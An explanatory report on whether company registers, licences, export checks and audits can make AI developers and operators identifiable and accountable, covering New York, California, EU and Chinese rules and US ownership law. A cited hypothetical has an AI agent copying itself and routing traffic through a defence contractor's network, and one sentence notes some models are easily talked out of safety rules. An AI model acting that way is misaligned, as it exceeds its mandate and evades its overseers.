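# Using company registers, professional licences, export-control checks and audits to hold AI developers and operators accountable

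## What does accountability for AI require, and what can an existing attestation add?

Lawmakers and researchers want to hold people accountable for what AI models do, and using existing checks, though they weren't designed for AI, looks cheaper than inventing new ones. A company register records which firms legally exist and who may act for them. A licensing board vouches that a doctor or an engineer has the necessary training, an export authority checks who ends up with sensitive goods, and an auditor reports whether a company's account of itself is accurate.

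Accountability for AI may fall on developers, who train or substantially modify a model, and on operators, who run a model or offer it to others. One company often does both. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer may not know who the operator is. Operators also run AI agents, which take actions such as executing software or making purchases with little step-by-step direction, and those actions may be hard to trace to anyone.

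### Accountability and its five links

The idea of accountability began with something like a register. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they possessed, and royal agents entered the results in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens starts from that episode in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the standard source on the concept, and defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning an authority such as a court, a regulator or a professional tribunal. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

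Bovens includes the possibility of a sanction in his definition of accountability, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The sanction can take forms other than a fine. A minister may have to resign, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress. For the same reason, Bovens argues that transparency is not enough for accountability. A developer that posts a safety report on its website is being transparent, but no particular authority has to read the report or can demand answers about it.

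Bovens was writing about European officials, who are fairly easy to find. With AI, a good deal has to happen before any forum can ask its questions, so it helps to divide the relationship into five links:

1. Identify. Someone must be able to name the person or company that trained or ran the model.
2. Reach. A court or regulator in some jurisdiction must have power over that person or company. Company registration helps here, as McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, point out, because a registering firm has to name an agent who can accept legal papers.
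3. Connect. Evidence must tie the person or company to the particular model, or to the particular use that did harm.
4. Judge. The authority needs a standard, and enough information to compare the conduct with it.
5. Impose a consequence. The person or company must have something to lose, and the authority must be able to take it away.

The later literature on accountability divides the work in a similar way. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves establishing facts, assigning responsibility, applying standards and having the capability to sanction. This report lists identification and reach separately because they are in doubt more often with AI than with government.

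Connecting an act to a responsible party is probably the link that AI strains most. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's access point. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the routing. The big companies involved would be easy to name and sue, but the investigators have no way to tie the act to any of them. Arbel and colleagues call a tie between each AI action and a human principal "thin" identity, and they compare it with the know-your-customer rules under which banks link transactions to identifiable people. They also argue that holding humans liable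 will not be enough once agents act more independently, and that law will have to aim some penalties at the agents themselves. But where a human should be liable, they see finding that human as the necessary first step.

Existing technical standards do not link an AI agent to whoever is legally responsible for it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) review the protocols agents use to log in and communicate. They find that these can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. They propose their own architecture to close this "legal attribution gap", so they have reason to overstate its size. Still, they seem right that login standards, which can determine whether a program may open a file, were not designed to determine who is liable if the file leaks.

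In other cases, the company is easy to identify and find, but it is hard to judge whether it took adequate precautions. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. A better company register would not help a court decide whether those safeguards were adequate.

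Accountability can also fail at the last step, when a court tries to collect. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers giving AI agents legal personhood and notes that each agent would then need assets in its own name that a court could seize. The same reasoning applies to a shell company, which exists legally but does little or no business of its own. A court can have jurisdiction over the company and rule against it, yet find nothing to seize.

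How much an attestation adds depends on which link it strengthens. If, for illustration, each of the five links holds 90% of the time and the links fail independently, all five hold in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. A perfect register that made identification certain would raise this to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If identification instead holds only 30% of the time and the other links still hold 90% of the time, the chain holds in about 20% of cases, and the same register more than triples that. A company register therefore helps a lot where anonymous operators are the problem and rather little in a dispute like California's.

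Even when a company is well identified, outsiders struggle to tell which of its many people contributed what. Bovens discusses this as "the problem of many hands". A forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that it doesn't have to find the guilty official, or it can judge each individual by what they did, as a medical tribunal does with a physician. Company registers support the corporate approach and professional licences the individual one, so choosing between them partly means choosing whom to blame.

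### What an attestation is

Certifiers and accountants use "attestation" as a technical term with different meanings. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards bodies' vocabulary for testing and certification, defines it as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. Before issuing the statement, a body gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, reviews it and reaches a decision. The result is a "declaration" when a company does this for its own product, a "certification" when an independent body does it, and an "accreditation" when the statement concerns a certifier's competence and impartiality. According to the same document, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

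For accountants, an attestation is a type of engagement. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of an international standard for assurance work beyond financial audits and reviews, someone other than the accountant measures the subject against set criteria. The accountant then concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. American usage is similar. *AT Section 101*, from the US audit regulator PCAOB, covers reports on a matter, or an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible.

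A developer might write, "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release, as our policy requires." Standards bodies may already count this as an attestation, though only a first-party one, if the developer has gone through the required steps. Accountants count it as one only after an outsider has examined the claim. Accountability requires that outside examination. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on checking the most capable general-purpose models, concludes that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight. A workable definition of an attestation for all the bodies in question is therefore a statement by an identifiable body or person that it has checked something about someone else and found it to be true. This includes licences, audit reports and register entries, provided that the registrar checked the entry and did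 not just file what the company sent.

The "something" comes in four main kinds, and a true statement of one kind is no evidence for another.

A company register records a firm's identity. An extract may correctly show that the firm exists, when it was formed and who its directors are, but it doesn't show whether the firm's engineers can secure a model or what the firm has done with one.

Licensing boards and accreditors assess competence. In 2012 a fire destroyed a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified. The accreditation covered the auditors' ability to inspect factories. Even if it was sound, it did not show whether they had inspected this factory properly or whether its workers could escape a fire.

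Export authorities are concerned with end use, which a site inspection may not reveal. Inspectors who find every AI chip in the data centre where the buyer promised it would be have learned where the chips are, and perhaps who holds them, but not whether the company renting them by the hour is training a model for somebody else. ISO/IEC distinguish validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, from verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true. A buyer's promise about end use can only be validated before shipment, because verification requires the goods to be in use.

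Auditors examine conduct. An auditor might correctly find that a developer followed its published safety policy throughout 2026, even if the developer's real owner was hidden behind nominees. The finding would also remain true if a customer later used the model for fraud.

### Borrowing a record

An American driving licence certifies that its holder may drive, but bars also accept it as proof of age and airports as proof of identity. Borrowing means relying in this way on a record made for another purpose. It works for the licence because the issuing office checks names and dates of birth. A bank would not accept the licence as proof that a customer can repay a loan, because the office does not check the holder's finances.

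Using an existing attestation has practical advantages. The record already exists, the office that keeps it has staff and premises, and the law already punishes some people who lie to it. A purpose-built system has to create all of that. McKernon and colleagues propose national registries of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Although they want the scheme kept minimal, it would still require developers to register before deployment and to confirm or update entries twice a year, with fines set as a percentage of turnover. Businesses that use frontier models would have to verify that the models are registered. Governments would run the registries themselves and outsource little.

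Their proposal also shows the weakness of borrowing existing attestations. The summary lists eleven kinds of information a model registry should hold, among them the computing power used in training, the origin of the data, the results of safety evaluations and the security protecting the model. An ordinary company register could supply only one, the basic facts about the organisation. Borrowing takes little work largely because it leaves out the other ten.

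When the state relies on a private opinion, it can also give that opinion something like the force of law without making it any more accurate. Credit rating agencies sold opinions about the risk of bonds and other financial instruments, and regulators then used the ratings to decide, for example, how much capital a bank must hold. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) reports that the agencies made exorbitant profits during the financial crisis, and that many observers thought they had favoured private interests and failed spectacularly at judging risk.

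Those three scholars supply a general theory that covers borrowing. Most accounts of regulation have two parties, a regulator who makes rules and a target who must follow them. Theirs adds an intermediary, who stands between the two and affects the target's behaviour. Regulators turn to intermediaries for capacities they lack or would find expensive: field staff, expertise, independence, and legitimacy in the eyes of those they regulate. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has too few inspectors for imported food, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who do much of the inspecting. In AI, the regulator might be a state legislature or an AI agency, the target a developer, and the intermediary a registrar, a licensing board or an audit firm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that banks and airlines already work this way when they verify the identity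 of customers and passengers for the authorities.

The relationship between a regulator and a third party can be formal, as when a regulator hires an auditor, or tacit, as when a regulator writes a rule expecting some third party to respond to it. Much of the reliance on existing attestations would be tacit. The clerk who enters a new company in a register may not know that an AI agency will rely on the entry, and so has no reason to check it more carefully.

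Intermediaries have interests too. Abbott and colleagues describe how targets can capture the intermediary that is supposed to watch them, particularly when the target pays for the service and can take its business elsewhere. Intermediaries can also sway the regulator. Inspection firms prefer checking documents, which costs less than visits, and press for rules that documents can satisfy. Accreditation is the usual remedy, but then somebody has to check the accreditor, and Abbott and colleagues acknowledge the risk of an infinite regress. In a later article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, the same three stress how intermediaries are selected and by whom. A borrowed intermediary is an odd case here because the AI regulator did not select it.

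### Coverage, resistance and adaptability

Anyone who wants to borrow a record has three things to find out about it.

Coverage is the share of relevant people and companies for whom the record exists. A company register omits an individual who downloads an open-weight model at home, and a licensing board covers only occupations that need a licence. Coverage also depends on what the issuer examined, which ISO/IEC call the "scope of attestation". A hurried buyer can mistake a certificate for one office or product for a certificate for the whole company.

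A check's resistance to forgery and evasion is the effort needed to defeat it. Forgery means producing a false record, such as a doctored licence, while evasion may not require one. For example, someone can set up a shell company, pay the fee and file accurate papers, and the registration will be genuine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives another example, in which a developer avoids checks on the location or shipment of hardware by renting data-centre capacity in a different jurisdiction. Better seals and signatures stop forgery but do very little about evasion, which has to be countered with wider coverage or questions about ownership and purpose.

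Adaptability here means how much would have to change for an existing record to cover AI, whether that is a new field on a form, a new statute, or a profession that does not yet exist. Accountants have extended their attestations to claims about sustainability, cybersecurity and digital assets. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023 obtained outside assurance on at least part of it. The same article reports that the profession's standards board put a revision of the American attestation standards out for comment in February 2026. If the board adopts it, the new rules will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, more than three years after the proposal.

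### Two kinds of error

A check can pass someone it should have stopped (a false acceptance) or stop someone it should have passed (a false rejection). Accountants call the risk of a false acceptance "engagement risk", which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text defines as the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. Practitioners accept more of this risk in a "limited" engagement than in a "reasonable" one. The definition does not cover faulting a company whose information was correct.

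A check on AI customers can wrongly accept a dishonest one or wrongly refuse an honest one. Both errors matter, and they are hard to balance because bad actors are rare. Suppose 1,000 honest and 10 dishonest customers apply to rent computing power, and the provider's check stops 90% of the dishonest ones but also refuses 5% of the honest ones. One dishonest customer gets through, and 50 of the 59 applicants refused, about 85%, are honest. The honest applicants refused would probably be those whose documents look unusual, such as a university group with no company behind it or a start-up from a country with a poor company register.

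Dishonest applicants can try one provider after another, so a check that looks strict at any single provider can be weak across the market. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and providers do not share their refusals, seven attempts give a better than even chance of getting in (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

Neither error rate includes mistakes that come from borrowing an attestation for a new purpose. If a cloud provider correctly identifies a customer who goes on to train a dangerous model, its identity check has worked. But a regulator who took that check as a sign of safe conduct would be mistaken, because nobody had examined how the customer behaved.

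## Which AI developers and operators do AI laws already identify?

New York, California, the European Union and China already use AI laws to collect information about AI companies directly. Using a company register or a licence is therefore worthwhile only if it identifies someone these laws miss, or supplies a fact that AI regulators don't already get. The laws identify the largest developers fairly well, but most people could name those companies anyway. They identify smaller developers and operators much less well.

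### New York's register of large developers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose gross revenues, together with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. From 1 January 2027, such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight.

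Affiliates are companies under common control, so an AI laboratory inside a large technology group has to count the whole group's revenue. A start-up whose investors hold minority stakes without control counts only its own revenue. Investment isn't revenue, so such a start-up could spend a billion dollars on training and stay off the register until it earned enough from customers.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires a registrant to disclose every name under which it does business, its main address, its New York offices, and three people whom officials can contact. The registrant must also disclose some of its beneficial owners, meaning those who actually hold a stake, whatever names appear on the documents. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds 5% or more, or who did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent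 is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%.

Because of that jump, a founder with a 20% stake would appear in the statement while the company was private and could disappear from it after the company listed on a stock market. Large listed companies seldom have a majority owner, so many of their lists will probably be empty. The act does not define "beneficially own", so it is unclear how to treat a founder who has 15% of the shares but most of the votes. It also accepts "persons or entities" as owners, so a developer can apparently name an investment fund without naming the people behind it.

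Section 1428 does not require the state to check a statement before accepting it. Until someone does, the register only records what companies have declared about themselves, which falls short of an attestation. The office that runs the register can demand more information, so it could add a check. A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. If a large developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

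The office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, is new and small. Spangler (2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) reported on its first full-time employee in September. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The law requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but does not require it to publish who owns them. Being inside a financial regulator may help the office, since Narayan (2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

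### California's law without a register

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same two thresholds. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) does not require developers to register or disclose their owners. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally. With each new frontier model, any developer above the computing threshold, large or not, must publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date and the intended uses.

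Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's main addition for identifying developers is therefore the disclosure statement. California has to find out for itself who is covered. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group arguing for a stronger federal law, but it has a point, because outsiders usually can't see how much computing power went into a model. A developer that passed the threshold and kept quiet might go unnoticed for some time.

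California's legislators seem to have anticipated this. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in carrying out the law.

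In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or to talk out of their safety rules than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

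### Representatives and a database in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many more developers. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from roughly 10²³ training operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, and no revenue test applies. Since August 2025, a provider based outside the EU has had to appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a new general-purpose model on the European market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy of it and the provider's contact details for ten years, and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must stop representing the provider and tell the AI Office why.

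This gives European officials someone in their jurisdiction to contact. But the fines for breaching the rules on general-purpose models fall on the provider, whose assets may be elsewhere. The representative has to show the AI Office its written mandate only on request, so the Office may not know a representative exists until it asks.

Open-source models are exempt from the duty to name a representative in the EU if their licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them and the developer publishes the weights and basic technical information. A licence that forbids some users or uses does not qualify. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission publishes a list of such models. Foreign developers can release other open-source models across Europe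 without naming anyone there. This spares volunteers and universities an expense, but it leaves no contact person for models that anyone can copy and that no company supervises after release.

The Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers must register themselves and their systems before selling them. Public authorities that use such systems must register too, but private employers and banks generally don't have to. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for uses like these until December 2027 at the latest.

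### China's filings

China identifies more operators than Western countries do because its laws apply to services offered to the public. Under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require a security assessment for services with the same potential influence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had accepted 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

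In China, a business that builds an app on someone else's filed model completes a lighter registration with the regulator's local office and must display the model's name and filing number. This links a particular operator to a particular model, which no American or European law does for ordinary apps. However, the system exists largely to control online content, so the generative AI measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a very dangerous model for internal use without having to file under them.

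### What became of model registers

McKernon and colleagues based their proposed registries of frontier models on registers in other dangerous or sensitive industries. European chemical suppliers register each substance they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins disclose who has access to them, and officials then inspect the premises and run background checks on key staff.

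Some governments have introduced partial forms of registration. The European Commission's list of systemic-risk models and China's filings are registers of a kind. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York later created a register of companies. Of the eleven kinds of information that McKernon and colleagues wanted in a register, New York's law requires only the basic facts about the organisation. The public transparency reports add the model's purposes and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments.

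Neither document has to state how much computing power went into the model, although who must file depends on that figure. New York's office could require it on the registration form, but could do little about the lack of a duty on businesses to use only registered models, which McKernon and colleagues propose. Under such a duty, a customer might notice that a developer had never registered, which otherwise only officials or informants are likely to discover.

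### Who is missing

The gaps differ between jurisdictions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that countries and American states still disagree on scope and key definitions. The position for five groups is roughly as follows.

| Group | New York and California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer above 10²⁶ operations with revenue of $500 million or less | Publishes a basic report, does not register | Notifies the Commission; appoints a representative if foreign | Files if its public service could sway opinion |
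| Foreign maker of an open-weight model below 10²⁵ operations | No duty | No representative if the licence is fully open | Files if its public service could sway opinion |
| Person who modifies a downloaded model | No duty in practice | No duty unless the modification is very large | Files or registers if the result is such a service |
| Business running someone else's model | No duty | Public bodies register high-risk uses | Registers if the app is such a service |
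| Anonymous user | No duty | No duty | Provider must check identity |

Developers in the top row have duties in New York and California but face few consequences for ignoring them. A company with a 10²⁶-operation model and $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours, but the civil penalties in both states' acts apply only to large frontier developers. According to SB 53's preamble, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The number of developers the American threshold leaves out is uncertain, but the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, when only a few were above 10²⁶.

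New York's law does not exempt foreign makers of open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy, so a big foreign company that posted the weights of a 10²⁶ model online, where New Yorkers could download them, would probably have to register. If it refused, the attorney general would have to collect a penalty from a company that might have no office or bank account in the state. The law does not cover most foreign makers of open-weight models, because their models or revenues are too small.

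Many people modify downloaded models. Alibaba reported in 2025 that others had built more than 100,000 models on its open-weight Qwen family alone. New York and California count someone as a frontier developer only if that person has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and a typical modification uses a tiny fraction of that. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, that means more than 10²⁴, which is far more than a hobbyist could use and much more than it takes to remove a model's safety training.

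Operators are the largest group of businesses outside the American laws. New York's registration duty covers operating a model, but only for companies that are already large developers, so a shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds has nothing to file. A bank that does the same already has a banking licence, so the regulator can identify it and go straight to asking about its conduct. *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the department that houses the AI register asked for information on how banks, financial technology firms and AI developers deploy and supervise agents that act for customers.

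There is no reliable count of anonymous users. Chinese rules on AI-generated content, in force since January 2023, require providers to check users' real identities, for example through a phone number. But if someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a home computer, no provider checks their identity.

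## Can a company register show who is behind an AI developer?

Company registers include many of the firms that AI laws miss. Any business that wants limited liability (its owners normally lose no more than they put in) has to register, whether it trains frontier models or resells another company's chatbot. How much the entry reveals depends on the country. An American state usually records a name, a registration date and an address for legal papers. Britain also publishes the directors and main owners, and has been checking their identities since November 2025.

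### What forming a company puts on record

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. To form one, a person called the incorporator files a short certificate. Delaware's corporation statute requires the certificate to give the company's name, its registered office and agent in the state, its purpose, the shares it may issue, and the incorporator's name and mailing address. The purpose can be any lawful activity, so a company need not say that it plans to train AI models. The incorporator is often a lawyer or an employee of a formation service, and their role ends once the company has directors. The certificate does not list shareholders. The company reports its directors' names to the state later, in an annual report.

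A Delaware limited liability company (LLC) discloses even less. Its certificate needs only a name and a registered agent with an address, and the company files no annual report. The state's Division of Corporations checks that the document is complete, the name is available and the filer has paid, but it does not ask the incorporator to prove who they are.

A British founder has to disclose more. The application to Companies House, the UK registrar, names the directors, the first shareholders and anyone with "significant control". Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) describes a PSC as someone who may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions. Since 18 November 2025, Companies House has refused to form a company until its directors have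 verified their identity, while PSCs get another 14 days to verify theirs.

Until recently, Companies House had no power to verify what people sent it, and its register listed Jesus Christ and Darth Vader as directors, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). It now screens applications for signs of fraud. In the year to March 2026, it blocked 9,556 applications to form a company, four times as many as the year before, and let 815,280 through, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). It therefore blocked a little over 1%, but it is unknown how many of the others it should have blocked.

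### An address for legal papers

A lawsuit can't get far until the plaintiff has delivered the papers to the defendant. American states therefore require each company to name a registered agent, a person or firm with a street address in the state who accepts papers on the company's behalf. A developer can't avoid a lawsuit by having no office, because the plaintiff can deliver the papers to the agent. Once the agent has them, the company's time to respond starts running, and if it doesn't respond, the court can rule against it by default.

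This only works where the company has registered. A firm from elsewhere that does business in a state must register there and appoint an agent. A foreign developer that only posts a model's weights online probably isn't doing business in that sense, so it may have no agent anywhere in the United States.

Many agents are commercial firms that represent thousands of companies for an annual fee. They aren't responsible for what their clients do and don't hold their clients' money. An investigator may learn more from an agent's customer file than from the public register, if the agent kept one. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman quote a company provider on its approach to confidentiality: "no information is taken, so none can be given".

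In Britain the registered office serves the same purpose as the agent. Companies House removed 151,000 registered office addresses during 2025–26 as part of its work against address misuse, so a plaintiff who relies on the register may write to someone unconnected with the company.

### Who owns an American company

American states have mostly recorded that a company legally exists, but not who its beneficial owner is. Suppose a Delaware LLC sells access to an open-weight model that it has modified to clone voices. The LLC belongs to a second LLC in Wyoming, which belongs to someone living in Lisbon. Both states' records can be complete and accurate without containing that person's name.

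Congress tried to fill the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. Companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* notes that FinCEN's database was not public, so it would have helped police and prosecutors more than someone suing over a cloned voice.

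The duty to report beneficial owners began in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, federal judges in Texas suspended it nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025, and two weeks after the last of those orders lifted, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies. An interim rule of March 2025 exempted every company formed in the United States. The final rule, in force since 14 August 2026, makes that exemption permanent.

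About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, roughly 0.06% of the number of companies originally covered, still have to report. They don't have to name any American owners. In a one-time review of its database, FinCEN will also delete what it already holds on domestic companies and on people it reasonably believes to be American. A later administration that wanted to restore the rule would have to collect millions of reports again.

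The U.S. Treasury argues that nearly all of these companies are honest. In its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent says the rule relieves millions of law-abiding owners of a burden "without compromising our national security". New York and 20 other states sued in October 2026 to overturn the rule, saying the administration ignored what Congress intended, according to MLex's *US states sue to overturn Trump rule removing beneficial ownership requirements*. The Act itself is still law. A federal appeals court held in December 2025 that it was within Congress's powers, and a request for Supreme Court review of that decision was pending in August.

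Even in its original form, the Act would have given AI regulators little information about the large laboratories, because it exempted any company with an American office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and over $5 million in domestic sales. Congress was targeting small companies with no visible business, and their owners are now the hardest to find.

New York's own ownership law does almost nothing to show who is behind an AI developer. The state's LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026, but it relies on definitions in federal rules that the Treasury had recently narrowed. Legislators passed an amendment to end that reliance, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025 (Cozen O'Connor, *Governor Hochul Vetoes S8432*, 2026). The law therefore applies only to LLCs formed outside the United States. Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked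 Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) puts these at 0.04% of LLCs in the country. The group campaigned for the amendment, but its figure is of the same order of magnitude as the federal one. A small AI firm organised as a New York LLC files nothing about its owners, unlike the large private developers that the RAISE Act covers.

In 2026, New York City's tax officials ran into the same problem with a new tax on luxury second homes, which Brand (2026) describes in *NYC homes hidden behind LLCs complicate pied-à-terre tax rollout*. The city sent notices to about 17,000 addresses, more than half of them owned by trusts, partnerships, corporations or LLCs. The finance department's lawyer told a court that the department lacked the information to work out whether the person behind such an entity lived in the home. An AI regulator looking for the owner of a small model company would have no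 better records.

Banks are the main remaining source of ownership information. Bisanz and colleagues point out that banks must still ask a company who its beneficial owners are when it opens an account. The answer stays in the bank's files, so an investigator has to know which bank to ask and have the legal power to make it reply.

### How easily can someone buy an anonymous company?

Findley and colleagues tested whether firms that form companies for a fee check their customers' identities. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they made 7,466 approaches to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would have to show. International standards require countries to be able to trace a company's real owner. The researchers counted a firm as compliant if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo ID.

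The researchers randomly assigned several versions of the email to providers, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the control version, the sender was a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In another, the sender was a consultant who lived in a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, the sender was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia. All the senders wanted confidentiality.

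| Sample and version | Emails | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Offered a company with no ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, control | 1,118 | 11.1% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 44.9% |
| International, corruption | 429 | 8.4% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 53.6% |
| International, terrorism | 425 | 10.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 58.1% |
| United States, control | 829 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 72.6% |
| United States, corruption | 533 | 9.8% | 0.2% | 10.1% | 78.2% |
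| United States, terrorism | 557 | 9.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 82.2% |

(The table leaves out providers that asked for weaker proof of identity.)

American providers refused the apparent terrorist less often than the harmless-looking consultant, but they also ignored the apparent terrorist more often, which might have been a way of refusing. To check, the researchers sent the providers that hadn't replied a bland message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the terrorism emails went unanswered 10 to 13 percentage points more often than the control emails, and because the emails were randomly assigned, that extra silence probably includes some refusals.

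On average, a customer had to approach about 12 providers in the international sample, or 11 in the American one, before one offered a company without asking for any identity documents. Only 10 of the 1,722 American providers asked for certified identification. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality cut requests for certified ID in the international sample from 18.9% to 14.2%.

The differences between countries are more encouraging. A customer needed about 25 approaches to get an offer of a company without ID in tax havens, against 8 in rich developed countries, and providers in Jersey and the Cayman Islands never made such an offer. The researchers attribute good results like these to governments licensing and auditing the firms that sell companies. Mentioning the international standard to providers made little difference. But when emails to American providers mentioned that the tax authority,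 the IRS, enforced disclosure, offers without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, so providers seem to respond to an enforcer they know.

The experiment measured providers' offers, not completed sales, because buying companies under false names would have been a crime. Some providers may have asked for documents before completing a sale. The original round ran in 2011–12 and a repeat in 2020–21 (Findley, Haberly and colleagues, 2022), both before Britain began verifying identities.

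### Britain's identity checks

*Global Shell Games* doubted that registrars would ever do this work, because registers were passive archives and few if any had the capacity or desire to change. Companies House has since changed. A director or PSC can prove their identity through the government's online login, either with a passport or driving licence or by answering security questions. They can also go to an authorised firm, which must be in the UK and supervised by a British anti-money-laundering body. Either way, they receive a personal code, which they must file for each role they hold. Companies House can use the code to link one person's directorships across companies, so an investigator who identifies the director of one fraudulent AI service could find the director's other companies.

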